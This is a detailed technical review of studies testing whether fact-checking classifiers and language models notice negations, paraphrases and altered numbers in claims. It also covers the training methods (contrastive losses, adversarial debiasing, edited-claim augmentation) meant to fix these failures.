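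Part of the explanation may be that the original claims leave out small words, while the edited ones are mostly full sentences. MAC and GET both average the vectors of the words in a claim, so adding a few words such as "the" and "with" could change the result. One of Wu and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. GET correctly classified the claim about the bathroom floor as false, but it classified the paraphrase, "The photograph depicts a bathroom with an unusually painted floor", as true. It classified the flipped version, which is true, as false.

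RoBERTa made the same pair of errors on "Obama charge 28 percent tax on home sales", a false claim. It accepted the paraphrase "Obama imposes a 28% tax on home sales" and rejected the negation. Wu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't indicate how common each error is. Separate accuracy scores for the flips and the paraphrases would show that, but the paper doesn't give them.

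### How good the edits were

Seven people rated the edits of 100 PolitiFact claims. A flip got 2 points if it fully reversed the meaning, 1 if it changed the meaning without reversing it, and 0 if the meaning stayed the same. The scale for paraphrases was similar. The table shows the average total out of 200.

| Edit | Rule-based | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | 182.7 | 185.0 |
| Paraphrases | 136.4 | 174.8 |

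ChatGPT's flips lost 15 points in total. Each imperfect flip lost one or two points, so between 8 and 15 of the 100 were imperfect. By the same reasoning, 13 to 25 of its paraphrases were imperfect, compared with 32 to 64 of PEGASUS's.

If every imperfect ChatGPT edit turned a correct verdict into an apparent error, accuracy would fall by about 13 points. On Snopes, the verifiers lost 19 to 24 points, although nobody rated the Snopes edits. On PolitiFact, they lost about 9 to 13.5 points, so in this extreme case faulty edits could explain nearly all of the loss. However, some of the imperfect edits probably changed the meaning too little to affect the verdict.

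The rule-based paraphrases are also evidence against the explanation that faulty edits cause most of the errors. They are much worse than ChatGPT's, so they should have produced lower scores if that were true, but the verifiers scored about the same with both. Edit quality doesn't affect the score of a verifier that is blind to changes in meaning, because it repeats its verdicts whatever the new wording means.

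The rule-based flips can also produce wrong labels. When the program can't negate a true claim, it substitutes another claim from the dataset and labels it false, but that claim may be true, as more than half of PolitiFact's are. When it can't negate a false claim, it substitutes a randomly chosen piece of the evidence and labels it true, but the evidence may repeat the false claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, examined 100 false or misleading claims from MultiFC by hand and found supporting evidence for 40 of them. In 35 of those cases the evidence was itself misinformation.

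Wu and colleagues don't report how often the program resorted to substitution. A substitute that isn't the opposite of the original claim should get at most one point from the raters, so with a total of 182.7, the sample could contain up to about 17 of them. ChatGPT's version did not use substitution, so its results are more reliable.

### Predicting the verdict without the claim

A verifier might not react to "not" because it makes little use of the claim. Popat and colleagues' own verifier, also called DeClarE, uses the claim's text only to decide which words in an article deserve attention. They also tested a plain version without this attention step or any information about sources, so its classifier received only the articles. Its macro F1 was 0.78 on Snopes and 0.66 on PolitiFact, compared with 0.79 and 0.68 for the full verifier. Wu and colleagues later extended these two datasets.

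In *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on three of the four architectures, using MultiFC claims with labels merged into true and false. They trained each verifier on the claims alone, the evidence alone, or both. The table shows macro F1.

| Dataset | Verifier | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
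|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes | BERT | 62.3 | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| Snopes | MAC | 60.9 | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| Snopes | GET | 64.2 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| PolitiFact | BERT | 62.6 | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| PolitiFact | MAC | 62.4 | 64.6 | 66.1 |
| PolitiFact | GET | 63.0 | 63.0 | 65.7 |

Adding the claim to the evidence improved the score by less than three points in every case. *Automatic Fake News Detection* found that BERT did better without the claim when the labels were the sites' more detailed ratings. On PolitiFact, its macro F1 was 35.9 with the evidence alone and 29.2 with both. On Snopes, it was 32.1 with the evidence alone and 31.3 with both.

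The same paper illustrates the problem with two claims, "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". A search could return the same evidence for both, and a model that uses only the evidence would have to give both the same verdict. Wu and colleagues' test always creates this situation, so no edit would change an evidence-only classifier's verdict, and it would score exactly (1 + a)/3.

### How evidence reveals the verdict

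A classifier can judge a claim it hasn't seen partly because search results often include reports of the fact-check itself. Glockner and colleagues searched MultiFC for snippets that came from a fact-checking site or used phrases such as "hoax" and "fact-check". They found at least one such snippet for 69.7 per cent of the 16,244 false or misleading claims.

They then trained BERT to predict the verdict from evidence alone and tested it on 2,103 PolitiFact claims that had both leaked and other snippets. With six labels, its micro F1 was 57.9 when it received only the leaked snippets and 25.8 when it received only the others. On Snopes the difference was smaller, 66.0 versus 61.6, and came from BERT answering "false" more often.

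Popat and colleagues removed the fact-checkers' own pages, but other sites had copied them. Vo and Lee show three documents that MAC used to reject the claim that the actor Christopher Walken was planning to run for president in 2008. Two of them contain the words "status false", and MAC's attention concentrated on words such as "false" and "hoax". The claim that Walken was *not* planning to run would be true, but the documents would still contain "status false". A verifier that had learned to answer "false" whenever it finds this phrase would get the negated claim wrong.

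Such leaks could make a verifier give the same verdict however a claim is edited, but they can't fully explain the behaviour of MAC and GET, which changed many of their verdicts on edited Snopes claims. Source information also stays the same when a claim is edited, but it contributes little. Publisher and speaker information together raised MAC's macro F1 on PolitiFact from 66.8 to 68.6, and publisher information raised it on Snopes from 77.1 to 78.7.

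### Claims can matter when "not" does not

A verifier may also rely on the claim and still ignore negation. When *Automatic Fake News Detection* gave BERT both the claim and the evidence, then removed the evidence snippets one by one, BERT's score fell only slightly, so BERT was probably relying mostly on the claim. Liu and colleagues argue that the cues in claims from fact-checking sites are mainly topics and events, whereas in FEVER-style datasets they are words such as "not". In one of their examples, most of the training claims about an accident are false, so a verifier learns to reject claims about it. Adding "not" to such a claim leaves its topic unchanged, which would explain why these verifiers tend to repeat their verdicts after a negation, unlike those that have learned FEVER's shortcut.

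Liu and colleagues' results from training and testing on different sites fit this account, though differences in writing style could also contribute to them. GET's macro F1 on PolitiFact was 65.7 after training on PolitiFact but 54.7 after training on Snopes.

In a second paper, *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) tried to make BERT rely more on the claim by removing features of style and emotion from the text. Keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives worked best on Snopes. Before this change, BERT's macro F1 was 0.3 points lower with the claim and evidence together than with the evidence alone, and afterwards it was 4.6 points higher. On PolitiFact, adding the claim still lowered the score. But this filter deletes adverbs, including "not", so the claim helped more on Snopes even though the filtered text no longer distinguished it from its negation.

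As a remedy, Liu and colleagues train two extra classifiers, one to predict the verdict from the claim's vector and one from the evidence vectors. The verifier learns to judge claims correctly while making both classifiers fail, which should force it to compare the two texts. When GET was trained on Snopes and tested on PolitiFact, this method raised its score from 54.7 to 57.8. They did not test negated claims, and the method adds no training examples in which "not" alone reverses the label.

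## Training on flipped and paraphrased claims

The Snopes and PolitiFact training data contain few pairs of claims that differ only in a "not", so Wu and colleagues added flipped and paraphrased claims. They also added a loss that pushes a claim's vector away from its negation's vector. On the extended test sets, the accuracy of MAC, GET, BERT and RoBERTa rose by 19 to 20 points on Snopes, but by only 4 to 8 points on PolitiFact.

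### Three versions of each claim and four losses

The training edits come from the same tools as the test edits, either a rule-based program and the paraphraser PEGASUS, or ChatGPT. One training claim is "Obama promised cut deficit half". Its flipped version is "Obama did not promise to cut the deficit in half", and its paraphrase is "Obama promised to cut the deficit in half according to sources". All three have the same evidence, but the paraphrase keeps the original label while the flipped claim gets the opposite one. This method flips both true and false claims, whereas CrossAug's generator rewrote only supported claims.

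The total loss has four parts:

L = L_ori + λL_con + μL_SF + νL_SI

L_ori, L_SF and L_SI are the cross-entropy losses on the original, flipped and paraphrased claims, and L_con is the contrastive loss. In the graph version, λ is 0.5, μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1, so an error on a flipped claim counts a fifth as much as one on an original. In the text-encoder version, λ is also 0.5, but μ and ν are both 1, so all three kinds of claim count equally.

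### The contrastive loss

For BERT and RoBERTa, the contrastive loss compares three vectors:

L_con = −log[ e^(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( e^(s(h, h⁺)/τ) + e^(s(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here h is the classification token's vector for the original claim and its evidence, h⁺ is the vector for the paraphrase, and h⁻ is the vector for the flipped claim. Cosine similarity, s, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ is 0.3, and a lower value would amplify differences in similarity.

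Suppose the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the original and the flipped claim 0.8. The two exponentials are e^3, or 20.1, and e^2.67, or 14.4. The paraphrase's share of their sum is 0.58, and the loss is −log 0.58, or 0.54. Training can reduce the loss by bringing the paraphrase closer to the original or by moving the flipped claim further away.

The graph version differs in three ways. It uses the claim's vector before GET combines it with the evidence, and it sets τ to 0.1. It also pushes the original away from every other claim in the same training batch and from their edited versions. With 32 claims in a batch, this adds 93 vectors to the denominator, on top of the flipped claim's.

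The table gives an invented example of how much this matters. The paraphrase always has a similarity of 0.9 to the original, and in the graph version the 93 other vectors have a similarity of 0.3.

| Similarity of the flipped claim | Loss, text-encoder version | Loss, graph version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.540 | 0.469 |
| 0.3 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| −0.8 | 0.003 | 0.207 |

Once the flipped claim is as distant as an unrelated claim, training in the graph version gains almost nothing by moving it further away, while training in the text-encoder version still gains from pushing it to the opposite side of the space. Part of this difference comes from the temperature, τ. With τ at 0.1, the text-encoder version would also have almost nothing left to gain at 0.3.

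### How much each verifier gained

The table shows macro F1 on the test sets extended with ChatGPT's edits. "Edits only" means that Wu and colleagues added the edited claims to the training set but did not use the contrastive loss. They tried this with GET and RoBERTa.

| Verifier | Snopes, before | Snopes, edits only | Snopes, full method | PolitiFact, before | PolitiFact, edits only | PolitiFact, full method |
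|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 58.8 | – | 78.3 | 55.4 | – | 59.4 |
| GET | 58.7 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 61.2 |
| BERT | 54.4 | – | 78.6 | 53.6 | – | 61.7 |
| RoBERTa | 54.2 | 75.7 | 77.9 | 53.1 | 56.7 | 62.1 |

RoBERTa gained 23.7 points on Snopes, 21.5 of them from the edited claims alone. On PolitiFact, the edited claims alone accounted for 3.6 of RoBERTa's 9.0-point gain and gave GET almost no gain.

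The last step, from edits only to the full method, is easiest to interpret for RoBERTa. With RoBERTa, the full method weights all claims equally, so the main change is the contrastive loss, which added 2.2 points on Snopes and 5.4 on PolitiFact. For GET, the full method also gives edited claims less weight, so the extra 6.1 points on Snopes may not all come from the contrastive loss.

The smaller gains on PolitiFact don't necessarily mean that the method worked less well there. A verifier that always reversed its verdict on a flipped claim and always kept it on a paraphrase would be as accurate on the extended set as on the original claims. BERT's accuracy on the original PolitiFact claims was only 63.1 per cent before the extra training, and afterwards it reached 61.8 per cent on the extended set, so it had little more to gain from consistency. RoBERTa also came close to its earlier accuracy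 on the original claims. GET and MAC fell further short, reaching about 61 and 59 per cent on the extended set compared with 69 on the original claims.

However, a classifier can be equally accurate on original and flipped claims without being consistent. If it scores 62 per cent on both, its pair accuracy (the share of pairs in which it gets both claims right) could be as low as 24 per cent.

The training also lowered scores on the original claims for the graph version, the only version for which Wu and colleagues report them. With ChatGPT's edits, its macro F1 fell from 80.0 to 77.2 on Snopes and from 69.1 to 68.0 on PolitiFact; with the rule-based edits, it fell to 76.8 and 68.8. They call these scores competitive, but on Snopes the loss is larger than GET's original lead over MAC.

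### Why the contrastive loss alone helped BERT but not GET

Wu and colleagues also added the losses one at a time. The table shows macro F1 on the extended Snopes set. They don't name the text encoder they used in this experiment, but the first and last scores match BERT's.

| Losses | GET | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original claims only | 58.7 | 54.4 |
| + contrastive loss | 59.3 | 76.9 |
| + labelled flipped claims | 71.2 | 78.2 |
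| + labelled paraphrases | 80.1 | 78.6 |

The second row is surprising because BERT improved by 22.5 points without labels for any edited claim, while the same step improved GET by only 0.6 points.

This may be because the two-way contrast moves a flipped claim to the other side of the classifier's decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss on the original claims separates true claims from false ones. If an original is on the "false" side, the contrastive loss keeps its paraphrase nearby and pushes its flipped version away, probably to the "true" side. BERT would then classify the flipped claim correctly without having been trained on its label.

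The accuracy figures fit this explanation. If BERT's prediction changed for every flipped claim and stayed the same for every paraphrase, its accuracy on the extended set would be about the same as on the original claims, 78.5 per cent. With the contrastive loss alone, it scored 77.1 per cent.

GET differs from BERT in both respects. Its contrastive loss puts little pressure on a flipped claim to move farther away than an unrelated one, so the flipped claim need not end up on the opposite side. The loss also acts on the claim vector before the evidence comes in, whereas BERT's acts directly on the vector that the classifier uses. Because GET's classifier also receives a separate evidence vector, its output need not depend on a difference between two claim vectors until labelled examples make that difference useful.

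Nobody has tested this hypothesis. One could measure how similar original and flipped claims are after training, and check whether the flipped ones cross the classifier's boundary. One could also train BERT with the other claims in the batch as additional negatives. The two-way contrast would be the likely cause if the gain then disappeared, but if it remained, the position of the loss or BERT's greater capacity would be a better explanation.

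GET's gain of 8.9 points in the last row may have a simpler cause. Most of ChatGPT's edits are full sentences, while many of the original claims are not. A verifier trained with labels for flipped claims but not for paraphrases could learn to reverse its verdict on any full sentence, and it would then get many paraphrases wrong. When the paraphrases are labelled too, the verifier can no longer use sentence form to identify flipped claims.

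### Has "not" become a sign of truth?

The extra training could also teach the verifier a new shortcut. Most original Snopes claims are false, so most of their negations are true. The verifier could therefore do well by labeling negated claims true and all others false, without using the evidence.

Wu and colleagues did not check for this, but their scores and the class counts in Xu and colleagues' paper allow a rough check. Suppose that every flipped claim contains a negation and no original or paraphrase does. Consider a rule that labels claims with a negation true and all others false. It is right on the false originals, their paraphrases and their negations, and wrong on the rest. On Snopes, where 73.2 per cent of the originals are false, its accuracy on the extended set is therefore 73.2 per cent. On PolitiFact, where 47.7 per cent of the originals are false, the rule scores 47.7 per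 cent and the opposite rule scores 52.3 per cent.

| Accuracy on the extended sets | Snopes | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: negated means true, otherwise false | 73.2 | 47.7 |
| Rule: negated means false, otherwise true | 26.8 | 52.3 |
| GET before the extra training | 60.8 | 56.7 |
| GET, edits only | 74.6 | 56.7 |
| GET, full method | 80.6 | 61.2 |
| RoBERTa before the extra training | 58.7 | 53.8 |
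| RoBERTa, edits only | 76.4 | 57.2 |
| RoBERTa, full method | 78.5 | 62.2 |

With the edited claims alone, GET beats the rule by only 1.4 points on Snopes and RoBERTa by 3.2. On PolitiFact, where the rule is useless, GET's accuracy did not change. This is what we would expect if GET had mainly learned that negated claims are usually true. About 73 per cent of negated claims in the augmented Snopes data are true, so negation predicts the label almost as strongly as "did not" does in FEVER, but in the opposite direction.

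The full method does better than the rule on both datasets. For GET on Snopes, the published scores also rule out a milder version of the shortcut, in which the verifier classifies ordinary claims normally but labels every negated claim true. The F1 scores imply that GET labelled about 28 per cent of the original claims true, and 42 per cent of the whole extended set. If it had labelled every flipped claim true, the flipped and original claims would account for all of that 42 per cent, so it would have had to label practically every paraphrase false. Its accuracy would then have been about 76 per cent instead of 80.6. GET must therefore have distinguished between true and false negated claims to some extent.

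The evidence for PolitiFact is much weaker. After the extra training, GET was right on 68.3 per cent of the original claims, which implies an average of about 58 per cent on the edited ones. If it did as well on paraphrases as on originals, it was right on only 47 per cent of the flipped claims, up from 31 per cent by the same calculation before the extra training. GET may have stopped repeating its old verdict on negated PolitiFact claims without learning when to reverse it.

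### Evidence from other tasks

Research on natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, gives reason to take the shortcut seriously. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied examples that crowd workers had edited slightly to change the label. Such edits are meant to remove shortcuts, but negated sentences were already mostly contradictions in the original data, and the edits made this imbalance worse.

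Models trained on the edited data relied on negation more than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. They were 49.6 per cent accurate on sentences with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" added, compared with 57.5 per cent for the models trained on ordinary data. On negated sentences that were not contradictions, they were 55.7 per cent accurate, compared with 63.3 per cent.

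Joshi and He also found that training on one kind of edit may not help with another. They trained RoBERTa on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and replaced 683 of the 9,427 training examples with ones in which a negation had changed. Accuracy on new negation edits rose from 62.6 to 72.9 per cent, but accuracy on edits that replaced a few words with others of the same grammatical type fell from 65.8 to 63.2 per cent.

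Their explanation is that the two examples in an edited pair have opposite labels but are identical apart from the edit, so training treats everything left unchanged as uninformative, even if it matters in other examples. They proved this for a simplified linear model with several useful features, only some of which the edits change. Under their assumptions, the edited data does more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77 per cent of the useful signal, measured by the squared distance between the two class averages. Almost all of Wu and colleagues' flips change a negation, so their verifiers could become more sensitive to "not" and less sensitive to a wrong name or date.

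*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) still finds the same cue in inference data, where every sentence with the phrase "nobody is" has the label "contradiction". Its method combines edited examples written by a language model with balanced sampling. For Snopes, a simple form of balancing would be to flip equal numbers of true and false claims, so that "not" alone would no longer predict the label among the added claims.

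### Tests that would settle the question

The simplest way to detect the rule is to score flipped versions of true claims and flipped versions of false claims separately, which needs no new data. The rule gets every flipped version of a false claim right and every flipped version of a true claim wrong. A Snopes test set with equal numbers of true and false originals would also reveal the rule, because it would score 50 per cent.

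A second check would be to train on one kind of edit and test on the other. Wu and colleagues made both rule-based and ChatGPT edits, but they report scores only for verifiers trained and tested on the same kind of edit. Those verifiers may partly have learned the style of one tool. For example, the rule-based program replaces some false claims with evidence passages, and a verifier could learn to recognise these passages by their length and answer "true".

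Negated claims that people wrote for other reasons would be a harder test, especially if about half of them were true. The test set should also include claims in which "not" leaves the verdict unchanged, as in "not only", because a verifier that has only learned to reverse its verdict at every "not" would get these wrong. It should also include claims that lose a negation instead of gaining one. Claims flipped with an antonym or a different number would show whether the training improved more than the handling of negation.

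A verifier that leans towards one verdict on negated claims may be correctable without retraining. *Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods* (2024) addresses a bias in which negation makes a language model more likely to answer "false". It assumes that an unbiased model would assign the same probability to a statement being true as to its negation being false, so any difference between the two probabilities reveals the bias. But this can't help a verifier that ignores "not". If it gives a claim and its negation the same probability p of being true, the two estimates for the original claim are p and 1 − p, which always average 0.5.

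### Contrast between verdicts instead of meanings

Contrastive learning does not help with negation unless the training data includes suitable pairs. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Evidence-aware Fake News Detection with Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) extends GET with a contrastive loss based on verdicts, producing a verifier called GETRAL. The loss pulls together the vectors of the true claims in a batch, does the same for the false ones, and pushes the two groups apart. These vectors already include the evidence, as BERT's do in the later method.

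GETRAL also trains on distorted evidence. It finds the article with the highest attention weight and shifts that article's vector in the direction that increases the classification loss the most:

e′ = e + ε g/‖g‖

Here e is the article's vector, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, and ε sets the size of the shift. The label stays the same, so the verifier learns not to rely too heavily on details of a single article.

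On the original claims, GETRAL reached a macro F1 of 80.6 on Snopes and 69.5 on PolitiFact. It scored 80.1 and 69.3 without the contrastive loss, and 80.3 and 69.4 with that loss but without distorted evidence. Wu, Xu and colleagues did not test flipped claims, but there is little reason to expect an improvement on them. The distorted evidence trains the verifier to keep its verdict after a small change rather than change it. The verdict-based contrast could train it to separate a claim from its negation, but only if both were in the training data.

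### Dual adversarial debiasing

Liu and colleagues' remedy, dual adversarial learning, alternates between two steps. In one, it trains the claim classifier and the evidence classifier on averages of the word vectors. In the other, it keeps those classifiers fixed and trains the verifier to minimise

L = L_main − αL_claim − βL_evidence

L_main is the verifier's own loss, and the minus signs reward it for making the two classifiers fail.

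Besides the transfer between Snopes and PolitiFact, Liu and colleagues tested verifiers on topics missing from the training data. They compared the method with product of experts and with a version of Schuster and colleagues' reweighting. The table shows macro F1 for these topics. The claims come from MultiFC, so the scores are not comparable with those of GETRAL or Wu and colleagues' method.

| Verifier and dataset | No debiasing | Reweighting | Product of experts | Dual adversarial |
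|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Snopes | 59.9 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| GET, Snopes | 63.6 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| MAC, PolitiFact | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| GET, PolitiFact | 61.8 | 62.4 | 62.2 | 63.5 |

When GET was trained on Snopes and tested on PolitiFact claims, adding the adversarial claim classifier alone raised its macro F1 by 2.0 points, adding the adversarial evidence classifier alone raised it by 1.8, and adding both raised it by 3.1.

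This method might complement training on flipped claims. The claim classifier would learn the cue "negated means true" from the augmented Snopes data, because the cue is in the claim alone, and training would then push the verifier to suppress it. However, the verifier could do so by removing the information about "not" from the claim's word vectors, which would make it miss negation again. Balancing the flipped claims first would reduce that risk, because "not" would then be a weak cue on its own. Nobody appears to have tried the combination.

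Large language models have since overtaken all these verifiers on the original claims. In *RoE-FND*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o1 was 85.2 per cent accurate on Snopes and 83.3 per cent on PolitiFact, compared with 81.4 and 69.4 per cent for GET. Their own method, RoE-FND, has a language model write one argument for each verdict and choose between them using lessons from earlier mistakes. It also transfers between datasets much better than GET. With lessons from PolitiFact instead of Snopes, its accuracy on Snopes fell only from 86.0 to 84.3 per cent, while GET's fell from 81.4 to 66.2 per cent when its training data changed in the same way.

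Yang and colleagues reverse the verdict the model has to defend, but not the claim, so their results don't show how these systems handle negation. If a verifier matched o1's accuracy on the original PolitiFact claims but ignored every edit, it would score only 61.1 per cent on the extended set, slightly less than RoBERTa scored after training on flipped claims.

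## Changed numbers: flipped claims without the word not

Almost all of Wu and colleagues' flipped claims add or remove a negation, so their results could reflect trouble with the word "not". A changed number can reverse a verdict without any negation. If the evidence puts US unemployment in February 2020 at 3.5 per cent, the claim that it "fell to six percent" is false. Language models much larger than BERT or RoBERTa often miss such changes, and ordinary training on claims and verdicts can make the models miss nearly all of them.

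### Six ways to edit a number

Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, tested ten models on statements about tables. Most of the models trained for the task lost far more accuracy when a changed number made a statement false than when a rewritten number left it true. The accuracy of DeBERTa, a text encoder related to BERT, fell by 6 per cent after edits such as turning 1.85 metres into 185 centimetres, and by 65 per cent when the new unit or the conversion was wrong.

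In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) defined six edits, partly based on this work, and applied them to claims that journalists had checked. The claims come from *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a collection built from the work of 45 fact-checking organisations. It has 15,514 claims with numbers or dates, of which 58 per cent are false, 19 per cent are true and the rest are conflicting. Aarnes and Setty left out the conflicting claims. They used the fact-checkers' articles as evidence, after removing the summaries of the verdict.

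A year later, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) used the same six edits to train models. The examples in the table come from this paper.

| Edit | Original | Still true | Now false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | fell to 3.5% | fell to three point five percent | fell to thirty-five percent |
| Approximation | matched 50 years | matched about 50 years | matched about 5 years |
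| Range | over 30 million filed | over 25–35 million filed | over 10–15 million filed |
| Random number | fell by 12 points | – | fell by 47 points |
| Masked number | rate of 3.5% | – | rate of #### |
| Negative number | earnings was 5% | – | earnings was -5% |

"Negative" here means inverting the value with a minus sign. None of the edits inserts "not".

Many of the false numbers are close to the true ones. In *NumPert*, false numbers written in words are only 10 per cent higher than the originals, and false approximations are between half and one and a half times the originals. The edits never make a false claim true, because correcting the number may not be enough if the claim is also false for other reasons. A model that tends to answer "false" will therefore do well on the flipped claims, and its bias will show only on edits that keep a claim true.

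Some of the labels are open to dispute. A claim with "####" in place of its number doesn't state a figure, so "not enough information" would be a natural verdict, but the two studies allow only true and false. How exact a number has to be also depends on the setting. Aly and Vlachos (2024) point out in *TabVer* that readers may accept "a hundred goals" for 101 on social media, but not in a scientific article. They add that people let round numbers be less exact than others, so "101 goals" would be a worse description of 100 than "a hundred goals" would be of 101.

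### Models without extra training

In their 2025 study, Aarnes and Setty gave several large language models the claims and articles with instructions alone. All of the models did badly on masked numbers, where the best score was 25.8 per cent, and most did badly on minus signs. GPT-5 got 19.7 per cent of the masked claims right and 33.3 per cent of those with minus signs. The models' scores varied more on numbers written as words. On false claims of this kind, GPT-5 scored 86.4 per cent, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 68.5 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini scored 56.8 per cent.

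The written reasoning of two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, explains some of the errors. They often treated a masked number as a blank, filled it in from the article, and approved the completed claim. They also read minus signs as misplaced hyphens, as a human reader might well do with an impossible figure such as a negative unemployment rate. These two edits therefore make the models look worse at comparing quantities than they are.

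Aarnes and Setty added warning examples to the prompt, one false claim for each type of edit, each with a sentence of evidence that contradicted it. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B's score on masked numbers rose from 16.4 to 67.6 per cent, but its score on ranges that included the right number fell from 62.2 to 44.4 per cent. All the added examples had the label "false", which seems to have made the model more likely to give that answer in general.

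### Ordinary training makes the failure worse

The 2026 study trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Aarnes and Setty used QLoRA, a method that stores the model's weights in a compressed form, keeps them fixed and trains small additions to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the original weight matrices. A and B are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W but at most rank 32. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, training adjusts 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

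Aarnes and Setty trained one version on unedited claims only and another on a mixture, half unedited claims and half claims with any of the six edits. They gave GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash only instructions, and did not test newer models. The table shows percentage accuracy on claims that were true before the edit.

| | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B, untuned | Qwen3-8B, unedited claims | Qwen3-8B, all six edits |
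|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True originals | 78.1 | 74.7 | 86.4 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| *Edited, now false* | | | | | |
| Number in words | 86.1 | 86.1 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 96.3 |
| Approximation | 92.7 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 8.6 | 95.7 |
| Range | 93.4 | 92.4 | 82.4 | 9.5 | 95.8 |
| Random number | 90.1 | 92.1 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 99.5 |
| Masked number | 17.0 | 19.6 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 100.0 |
| Negative number | 39.2 | 53.9 | 27.3 | 7.7 | 98.1 |
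| Average | 74.0 | 73.9 | 62.8 | 8.7 | 97.7 |
| *Edited, still true* | | | | | |
| Average | 80.3 | 73.6 | 84.9 | 95.8 | 91.4 |

Training on unedited claims raised accuracy on true originals from 86.4 to 95.8 per cent, but cut accuracy on the same claims with a false number from 62.8 to 8.7 per cent (fourth column). If the trained verifier ignored every edit, it would score 4.2 per cent on the false-number claims, because it would be right only where it had misjudged the original. The untuned model had some ability to detect a wrong number, and ordinary training removed almost all of it.

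Aarnes and Setty's explanation is that the training data contains no plausible claims that differ from their evidence only in a number, so the model learns to confirm a claim's surface form. The articles may also contribute. Even without its summary, an article that debunks a claim probably reads differently from one that confirms it, so a model could learn to predict the verdict from the article's wording, as verifiers can with Snopes and PolitiFact claims. Training a model on the articles alone would show how well they predict the verdict.

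The untuned model also writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while the trained versions give only the verdict. Losing that step may account for part of the collapse, but the version trained on all six edits skips it too and scored 97.7 per cent. The same network can therefore fail or succeed almost completely, depending on the claims in its training data.

The proprietary models' averages understate how well they compare numbers. Without the masked and negative claims, both average about 90 per cent, compared with 97 for the model trained on edits. They also reject more than a fifth of the true originals, which suggests that they lean somewhat towards answering "false".

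Smaller models improved too. After training on all six edits, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 88.4 per cent on the flipped claims, compared with 67.9 per cent for the untuned 32-billion-parameter model. A lighter method, which leaves the network unchanged and places 20 trained vectors before the text, reached 35.8 per cent with the 8-billion model. Aarnes and Setty reused QLoRA's settings for this method, so it might do better with settings chosen for it. They ran each version once and trained no models outside the Qwen3 family.

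### Comparing numbers or detecting edits

An edited claim can look different from an ordinary one, and a model can use that difference as a cue, much as it can use "not". For example, every claim with "####" in the training data is false, so a model can label all of them correctly without using the evidence.

That explanation doesn't work for numbers written in words, because each true claim has both a true and a false version in this form. A model that rejected every claim with a number written in words would have a pair accuracy of zero. The model trained on all six edits got 91.2 per cent of the true versions and 96.3 per cent of the false ones right, so its pair accuracy must be at least 87.5 per cent. For the model trained on unedited claims, pair accuracy can't exceed 7.4 per cent.

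Aarnes and Setty also trained models on one type of edit each. Every model scored at least 96 per cent on flipped claims with its own type of edit and did badly on at least one other type. For example, the model trained only on masked numbers scored 100 per cent on those and 17.6 per cent on false numbers written in words.

When a skill appears to transfer, the model must also be tested on claims that stay true. The model trained only on random numbers rejected 93.7 per cent of the false ranges, but it also rejected 81.6 per cent of the true ones. All of its edited training claims were false, and it seems to have learned to reject any range. The model trained only on approximations transferred better, correctly classifying 83.2 per cent of the false ranges and 82.1 per cent of the true ones.

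In the reverse experiment, they left one edit out of the mixture and tested the model on it.

| Edit left out | Accuracy on it, now false | Accuracy on it, still true |
|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 62.0 | 93.1 |
| Approximation | 97.8 | 54.0 |
| Range | 95.3 | 65.8 |
| Random number | 94.0 | – |
| Masked number | 13.4 | – |
| Negative number | 67.3 | – |

Aarnes and Setty conclude that masked numbers and numbers written in words are essential to the training, while approximations and random numbers are redundant. But approximations are redundant only for the flipped claims. A model that has never trained on them wrongly rejects almost half of the true claims with "about". Training on the five other edits didn't help with masked numbers, which supports the view that the model learns "####" as a cue.

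To answer the objection that the model only detects edits, they grouped the edited claims by how far the new number was from the old one. They argue that such a model would improve equally in every group, or most on the conspicuous changes. Instead, the gain was largest for small changes. The last column of the table is calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Size of change | Untuned | All six edits | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
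|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 88.0 | 95.5 | 7.5 | 62% |
| 10–25% | 90.1 | 98.6 | 8.4 | 85% |
| 25–50% | 94.1 | 99.4 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 50–100% | 94.1 | 98.8 | 4.8 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.7 | 99.6 | 2.9 | 88% |

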